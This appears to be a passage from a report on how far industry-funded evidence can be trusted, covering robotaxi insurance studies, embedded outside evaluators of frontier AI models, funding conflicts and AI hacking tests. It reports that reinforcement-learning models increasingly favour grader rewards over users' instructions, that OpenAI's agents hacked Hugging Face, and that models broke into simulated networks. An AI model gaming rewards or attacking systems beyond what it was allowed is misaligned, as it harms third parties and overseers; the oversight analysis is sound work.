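Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, even though Waymo had only two injury claims. If its true claim rate produced seven injury claims on average, it would have two or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. Seven would still be 73 percent below the human figure.

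Waymo's announcement called the paper a "Swiss Re study" and said it provided "robust evidence". Readers might not have realised that Waymo had supplied the data on its own cars and helped write the paper. Swiss Re also had a commercial interest. When Waymo (2022) announced the partnership, a Swiss Re executive described it as part of the company's work on "enabling insurance of autonomous vehicles". But Swiss Re would lose money if it insured robotaxis based on figures that overstated their safety, which is a reason to take its baseline seriously.

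The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the car insurers' crash-testing institute, which Waymo does not fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's federally required crash reports with police records of human crashes. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower overall, a smaller reduction than in the claims study, perhaps because police records include crashes that were the other driver's fault. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower overall.

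The check was only partly independent because the researchers needed Waymo's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such studies can cover only operators that publish their mileage. A robotaxi company with a poor record can avoid the comparison by keeping its mileage private, so Waymo's results can't be applied to the whole industry.

Not all insurers have accepted the evidence. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade association, said that insurers still needed "credible claims data" before they priced automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). It wanted figures on crash severity and repair costs. The request is reasonable, because a car full of sensors may be expensive to repair even if it rarely crashes. But the association's members also sell policies to ordinary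 drivers, and they would have fewer customers if robotaxis became widespread.

### Disasters larger than the policy

Robotaxi crashes are common enough for insurers to study and small enough for them to pay for. A disaster caused by an AI model might be too rare to study and too large to pay for. An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, as it does with deaths on the road, however much worse the damage gets.

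Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy that pays at most $100 million, and there is a 2 percent chance a year that the developer's model will cause $100 billion of damage. Research that cut the chance to 1 percent would save the public an average of $1 billion a year, but it would save the insurer only $1 million. If the research cost $5 million a year, the insurer would not pay for it.

Trout and colleagues call for an AI research body modelled on car insurers' crash-testing institute. It could do useful work on the everyday failures that lead to claims, and sharing the cost would stop each insurer from waiting for a rival to pay. But car insurers fund crash research because crashes cost them money every year, and insurers don't have that incentive to study AI disasters that have never happened. Trout and colleagues even advise insurers to exclude losses they can't currently insure,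 such as those from a failure at a major AI provider.

For the largest risks, one proposal is that AI developers might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with governments covering losses beyond a certain size. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a stronger reason to check one another than members of a voluntary standards body. They would still have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what the mutual could pay.

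*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that insurers could reduce risk most in catastrophic accidents other than product failures, because companies' own incentives are worst there. A developer that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to care how large the disaster is, so even an insurer with a limited stake may demand more care than the developer would take alone. The paper also says that governments must design any financial backstop carefully, because insurers will have even less reason to prevent losses if taxpayers cover too much of them.

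### When insurers are the ones using AI

Insurers' trade associations lobby on AI. State regulators have been developing a tool to examine how insurers use AI, and their national association, the NAIC, has published comments on it. In one letter, the American Council of Life Insurers asked for time to comment on a new version of the tool before its trial began. The council also asked states to run the trial consistently and to say how many companies they planned to examine.

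These are ordinary requests and don't suggest that life insurers have anything to hide. But an insurer that uses AI to set prices or reject claims has the same reason to play down the technology's faults as any other company that depends on it, and it doesn't have to pay the policyholders who lose out.

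## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Insurers learn about risks from claims, which come too late if an AI model helps someone make a weapon. Developers test for such dangers themselves, and some also let outside evaluators test their models or check their safety practices. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, so the developer can set conditions on what the evaluator sees and publishes. Those conditions have loosened since 2023, but developers can still withhold a great deal.

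### Early tests and confidential contracts

METR, the non-profit Beth Barnes founded, worked with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but later said that nobody should think it had audited them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

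By 2025 evaluators could often publish, but only with permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had approved reports by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. But a company can point out errors without the power to block publication. The contracts gave OpenAI that power, whether or not it ever used it to hide bad news.

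OpenAI also offered to pay all its assessors, and some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results.

One clause made the contract's terms confidential too, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Earlier that year, secrecy about an agreement with OpenAI had embarrassed one research group.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of several hundred original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

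Many contributors had not known about the funding. After someone complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

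Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the answers. A developer that holds the answers can still gain an advantage without training on them, for example by scoring several versions of a model and announcing the best one. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether to work on a project that OpenAI was paying for.

Epoch then explained publicly that OpenAI owned the questions it had commissioned. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 questions from OpenAI so that it could check scores independently. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, the one customers were buying, and it solved about 10 percent of the questions. OpenAI had tested a version that used more computing power, on an earlier set of questions, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated.

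Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. A $70,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for work on FrontierMath in March 2025. The list covers only donations, so Epoch has to disclose commissioned work, such as its work for OpenAI, separately.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR sent the company a checklist to confirm the assumptions behind its assessment but could not publish the answers (METR 2025). It had seen some unredacted documents but had to rely on Anthropic's statements for the rest.

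A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information. METR pays its own staff out of donations.

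METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do the research. If both judgements are right, the rate without AI's help would be less than one and a half times the old one.

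Readers could not check this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a big improvement on the Michigan report on vinyl chloride, whose readers could not have known that anything was missing. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about ambiguous material as well as its honesty.

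Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The safety argument has some force, since revealing how to speed up AI research could make the race between developers worse. It also suits a company with trade secrets to protect, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

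In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the statement and added that it might already have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

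Anthropic said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Those conclusions support the argument by Anthropic's chief executive that companies should slow down, and customers are unlikely to leave a company because its models are improving quickly.

An earlier METR review was more clearly unwelcome. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the case rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside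 a second one that reflected Anthropic's planned corrections, and advised readers to use the original.

This shows that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. It has not yet had to tell the public that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to use, which would harm the company much more.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access as well. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

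| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (first report) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
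| What the company can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
| What the evaluator can reveal | That redactions occurred and whether they mattered | How redactions and refusals limited its conclusions | The same, plus which requests for access OpenAI declined |

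Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail. OpenAI pays for the computing power but not for Transluce's work, and it must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. The committee will also receive an unredacted report.

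In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside platform. Apollo Research argues that the hack arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it would reach the committee, but the ban on publishing results about unreleased models would keep it from the public.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But OpenAI reportedly ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity before the July hack, and an evaluator who heard such warnings in conversation would need documents or OpenAI's confirmation to report them. If OpenAI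 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers a grader scores highly. METR sets its own priorities within the run, which OpenAI chose. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

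Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought it broke Altman's pledge. He acknowledged that it might satisfy the weaker commitments in the White House accord, which OpenAI cited instead.

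The pilots have only just begun, so the best published example is earlier work that Apollo Research did jointly with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises one result: as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. This is an awkward finding about OpenAI's training methods, but the company took part in the research, so the example doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI disputed a result.

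### The British government's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the main taxpayer-funded evaluator. The government set it up in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers design their own tests in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. No British law requires developers to give it unreleased models, so it also depends on their cooperation. What a developer can ask the institute to leave out is less clear than it is with METR or Transluce.

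One of the AI Security Institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, on a network with no active defences.

The institute has since moved to harder networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest one in every completed run, without human help. It cautioned that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the institute's setup had given the models extra access at the start.

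OpenAI was not very surprised by this result, though it sounds damaging. The company had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can attack well-defended systems on their own. The institute said its results supported that rating. A high score on a hacking test is also good publicity for a model's general ability, so developers may mind such findings less than evidence that their safeguards fail or their training goes wrong. An evaluator's independence is easier to judge from results that contradict the developer, as METR's review of the staff survey did.

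### Goodwill, friends and donors

Gyges (2026) is probably the harshest critic of these arrangements. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* was written in September, before Anthropic published its terms. It responds to Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can remove METR's evaluators at any time. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

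The evaluators mostly don't deny that they depend on developers' goodwill. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Their best answer is that they can now tell the public when a company refuses access, which would do some harm to its reputation. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one developer would not end its work. A less visible danger is that an evaluator will soften a report so that it gets invited back. Publishing the original draft, as METR did in May, makes such changes harder to hide, but it doesn't reveal criticism the evaluator left out of that draft.

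Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.

The donors overlap as well. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof. Coefficient also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026.

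METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half of its funding, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It says its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing in each assessment any conflict it could not remove. FAR.AI, another research group, limits revenue from AI developers to 10 percent of its total and says in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

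These policies deal well with direct payments, but do much less about friendships or foundations whose donors own shares in the company under test. Independence rules as strict as those in accounting might be impractical, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked alongside the developers' staff. That would be a good reason to train more evaluators elsewhere, but it wouldn't justify calling the present ones independent without qualification.

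Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to reconcile with its other large evaluation partner, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The car industry's Health Effects Institute splits its core costs between companies and a regulator, but AI has no equivalent. Three AI companies are planning a standards body that would accredit auditors, which would give those companies a say over who qualifies as an auditor.

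### Risks nobody is assessing

The embedded teams study a narrow set of dangers. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, METR's first report at Anthropic was about the speed of research, and the British institute's best-known tests involve hacking. None of this work would show whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager or whether a hiring tool is fair to job applicants.

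Part of the reply is that these evaluators have access that outsiders lack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for inside access because some of the worst risks of losing control of a model arise within the company, long before release. Anyone can test a public chatbot for bias or bad advice, so it makes sense to use scarce inside access for what outsiders can't see. In its other work, Transluce studies child safety and manipulation.

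Companies hold the records of users' conversations, which are probably the best evidence of harm to vulnerable people. Outside researchers can test how a chatbot answers a made-up teenager, but they can't find out how often real teenagers get a dangerous answer.

Even on the risks they do cover, evaluators lack agreed methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the danger of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to judge true or false. Accountants can sign off on books the public never sees because they agree on how to read them. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of their evidence so that researchers can develop comparable standards for AI, but Anthropic's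 redactions withheld from those researchers most of the evidence METR valued.

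## Which signals show that a source can be trusted

METR's readers had to trust its judgement about evidence that Anthropic would not let them see. People who read industry research are often in the same position, so they have to judge a source by who pays it, who governs it and what penalties it faces. The most useful signals help a reader estimate how many unfavourable results are missing, because that number affects how much weight a published result deserves.

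### What one favourable study is worth

Suppose 100 of 200 products are harmful, and each product is studied once. If a study finds no harm 20 percent of the time when the product is harmful and 95 percent of the time when it is safe, the studies would clear 20 harmful products and 95 safe ones. One favourable study would therefore lower the probability that a product is harmful from 50 percent to about 17 percent (20 of 115).

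Suppose a trade association pays for five such studies of each product and publishes one favourable study if it gets any. The chance that at least one of the five studies of a harmful product is favourable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A safe product will almost always have a favourable study. The association can therefore show one for 67 harmful products and about 100 safe ones, so the probability of harm falls only to about 40 percent. If it paid for twenty studies of each product, readers would learn almost nothing from the published one.

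The published study is the same in every case, so checking its methods would not reveal the difference. A reader who doesn't know about the other four studies will accept the 17 percent figure.

Registration would show how many studies the association started but did not publish. If the public knew that it had started five and would have published every favourable result, they could conclude that the four missing studies found harm, and the probability of harm would be above 99.9 percent. That conclusion is too harsh for most real gaps, because researchers also leave results unpublished out of neglect.

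The sums also assume that the studies' errors are independent. Five studies that all followed workers for too short a time, as the vinyl chloride makers' mortality study did, would probably all miss the same cancers, so publishing all five would not help much.

### Misleading people with real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this problem with a simulated community of scientists. The scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time. They don't know that the new one is better, and each starts with a random degree of belief that it is.

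In every round, the scientists who favour the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients. All the scientists then use the probability rule from the example above to revise their beliefs, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. The run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or is more than 99 percent sure of it.

The model also has policy makers, who start out sceptical, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. In the tobacco case, the theory the propagandist opposed was that smoking causes cancer.

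Chance alone gives the propagandist plenty of misleading results to use. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, a ten-patient trial will show fewer than five successes about 26 percent of the time. Twenty scientists, each running one trial a round, would produce about five such results. Under many settings of the model, the scientists became sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, although nobody had falsified or suppressed anything.

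Larger trials were the best protection. With 100 patients, about 13 percent of trials would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more of the scientists. Adding scientists generally didn't help if policy makers still listened to the same number, because the extra trials gave the propagandist more flukes to choose from.

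In another version, the propagandist pays for its own trials and publishes only those that help its case. It does best by making them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed, whereas a single large trial would almost certainly favour the treatment. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often cheaper and more effective than funding research. A reader who checks only who paid for a study would miss that tactic.

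Journalists who try to be fair can cause a milder version of the problem. Policy makers learned the truth more slowly when a journalist reported one result for each side every round than when the journalist picked two results at random.

The model shows that the strategy can work, and the evidence that it did work for tobacco comes from historians. The model's main weakness is that its policy makers take every result at face value without considering why the propagandist sent it. Someone who made the five-study calculation would be harder to fool. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying readers who adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided.

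### The ten cases compared

This table covers what outsiders were able to see in each case. "None known" means that the public record shows none.

| Case | Publication veto | Registration | Who chose the questions | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers and smog | Any member could block news of a device | None known | The companies jointly | Grand jury evidence, for states and cities that sued |
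| Vinyl chloride | The association and the European sponsors | None known | Mostly the companies | Internal papers, through lawsuits |
| Responsible Care | Companies controlled their own scores | None known | The association | Public emissions database |
| Drug trials | The company running the trial | Compulsory for many trials since 2007 | The company | Regulators' files, and some patient data on request |
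| Diesel institutes | None at HEI; EUGT tied payment to publication | None known | Independent scientists at HEI; sponsor and laboratory at EUGT | Confidential reanalysis at HEI; a lawsuit at EUGT |
| Car insurers' institute | None known | None known | The institute | Public crash grades and losses by model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company, over its own tests | None known | The companies | Mostly private |
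| New York campaigns | Each developer, over its own tests | None known | The associations | Public letters, mostly private tests |
| Insurers and AI | Each insurer, over its claims | Policy wording on public file | Each insurer | Private claims and prices |
| Outside evaluators | Developers can redact, within limits | None known | Evaluators and developers together | Inside access for evaluators only |

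The next table covers how each source spoke and what it stood to lose.

| Case | Individual or joint statements | Sanctions | Cost of being wrong | Statement against interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers and smog | Joint until the 1969 decree | A settlement without any admission | Low | None known |
| Vinyl chloride | Joint | A strict legal limit, then lawsuits | Low until the deaths became public | The association's mouse study |
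| Responsible Care | Joint | No expulsions by 2000 | Low | A reported rise in hazardous pollutants |
| Drug trials | Individual on trials, joint on policy | Fines, mostly uncollected | Low while a bad trial stays hidden | Some disappointing trials published plainly |
| Diesel institutes | Each institute for itself | HEI's funders can leave | HEI could lose one side's trust | HEI's support for the air pollution studies |
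| Car insurers' institute | Joint | None known | Insurers misprice policies | State phone bans had not reduced crashes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Joint | None for members | Low | A virology test on which OpenAI's model beat most experts |
| New York campaigns | Both | From 2027, for developers but not associations | Low | OpenAI's warning about biological threats |
| Insurers and AI | Individual, with some shared wording | None known | High for those selling cover | None known |
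| Outside evaluators | Individual | Developers can end access | Loss of reputation | METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey |

### Where each signal helped

The clearest warning sign was a sponsor's power to veto publication, as the rewritten Michigan report shows. But the lack of a veto is weak evidence that a source can be trusted if the sponsor can influence the work earlier, as EUGT could with the monkey study.

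Registration worked as a signal for drug trials, since the only newer antidepressant trials that went unpublished had no registry number. No AI company is known to register its safety tests this way, so the signal is untested for AI.

HEI shows the value of letting independent scientists choose the questions. It is hard to tell whether the AI Safety Fund does this, because the Forum hasn't named the people who select the fund's grantees.

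Access to data helped most where the law required it, as with the emissions figures that King and Lenox used. Confidential access, such as METR's at Anthropic, is weaker because readers can't check the evidence themselves.

In New York, separate statements showed AI companies and their backers taking opposite sides. The government had hoped for something similar from carmakers after 1969, but the record doesn't show whether regulators learned more from the carmakers' individual answers.

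Industry codes whose associations expelled members avoided attracting the worst performers, while Responsible Care, which had expelled nobody by 2000, attracted more polluting companies. A list of penalties an association has imposed is therefore a much better sign that it can be trusted than a rulebook alone.

How much a source would lose by being wrong depends more on the particular claim than on the institution making it. Car insurers' loss data deserves more trust than their institute's estimate of lives saved, because only errors in the loss data would cost the insurers money.

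Statements against interest are persuasive when they harm the speaker's interests in practice, as the chemical association's mouse study did. AI developers' warnings are harder to interpret, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising how capable the model is.

Adding these signals up into a score would be a mistake, because a source could do well on six of the eight and still publish only the favourable one of its five studies. Registration and veto rights deserve the most weight, since without registration a reader can't know how many studies a veto has removed. The ten cases can't supply exact weights, because several became famous only after a lawsuit exposed them.

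### What people do with a disclosure

The signal readers see most often is a line stating who paid. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such a disclosure can leave people with worse advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them to guess the value of coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent each guesser a suggested value. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The researchers told only some guessers about this conflict.

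Advisers who shared the guessers' interest suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The guessers discounted advice somewhat more when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69, and their average pay fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, though the fall in pay was not quite statistically significant.

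Cain suggests that advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

The jars were a flawed test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to their true value. A second experiment used house prices instead, and its 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds so that an adviser's reputation could matter. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. The effects on pay were similar to those in the first experiment.

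People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The warnings made no significant difference.

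Doctors reading about drug trials have shown the opposite tendency. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues sent 269 American physicians summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that the doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but were less willing to believe and act on company-funded trials, even large and well-designed ones. Kesselheim and his colleagues thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder.

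The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that the doctors may have been reasonable to give less weight to company-funded work. A reader can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting in a summary, so some caution is justified if these are more common when a company funds the research. The five-study calculation and Lundh and colleagues' review both support that caution.

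If doctors discount the results of every company trial by the same amount, a company gains less from running a good one. Doctors could instead apply a smaller discount when the company had registered the trial and published all its other trials of the drug. They would need a record of those other trials, which a funding statement doesn't provide.

Other experiments found little reaction of either kind. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how credible they thought an invented trial was. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

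Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, biased experts often believe what they say. But the coin and house advisers were mostly students with little reputation to protect, so an institute that publishes for decades may behave better after disclosing a conflict than they did.

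### Three sources on AI hacking

An industry body, an insurer and an outside evaluator have commented on the claim that AI models can break into computer networks on their own. They disagree less than their tone suggests, because each was discussing a different kind of network or attacker.

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified before Congress in June 2026 that "frontier agents can now autonomously perform complex cybersecurity tasks" (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He called the threat real, especially for small operators in water, energy and healthcare. He also said that the latest models continued a long trend and were not a sudden jump.

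Meserole's testimony was a joint statement for six companies that sell the models, and neither the Forum nor its members would face a penalty if it proved wrong. His admission of danger also advertised the companies' products, as the developers' warnings do. He said he would not advocate specific policies, but he advised officials to build on existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones.

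On the other hand, he cited sources that anyone can check. Some of his evidence for a steady trend is weak because it came from a software engineering test. Researchers had forecast a top score of about 87 percent by early 2026, but leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later scored 93 percent.

Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, was more dismissive. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) quotes him as saying that the alarming results were "only true where there are no defenses in place". He thought defenders had more advantages than attackers, partly because criminals could not build a model like Mythos themselves. Meserole had warned that they might not need to, because distillation can copy a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

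Everest would lose money if Williamson badly underestimated the risk of hacking, which is a reason to take him seriously. But he was answering a credit rating analyst at an industry conference, where an insurer has good reason to sound in control of its risks. Sclafane's account includes no claims figures to support his view.

Insurers don't all agree with him. Underhill (2026) reported in *Coalition* that the cyber insurer Coalition expected AI attacks to raise claims and premiums, a warning that could also help it sell policies. But in October, Sellers (2026) found in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper. Falling prices may mean that insurers expect few extra claims, or that they are competing hard for customers.

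A low count of AI-related insurance claims is still weak evidence of how often AI helps hackers. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz has confirmed few AI-related losses, but that most insurers have no system for tracking them and file many under cyber or product liability. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg".

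The British government's AI Security Institute has published the best evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The institute also reported the failures. It warned that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so its report already included Williamson's main objection.

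His objection has since weakened somewhat. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos solved a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to solve, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By December, OpenAI's models could also break into the institute's hardened, though undefended, network. But Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in tests against real software and hardware, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, another outside evaluator. It solved 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

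These sources are not fully independent, since Meserole cited the British institute's tests as part of his evidence. Treating his testimony and the institute's report as separate confirmations would count those tests twice. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, repeated evidence of this kind made policy makers easier to mislead.

Together, the sources strongly support the claim that models can break into weakly defended networks and, increasingly, into hardened networks that nobody is monitoring. They don't show how often a model would succeed against a company whose security staff were responding to the attack. The evaluators don't register their tests, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has run such a test and kept the result private.

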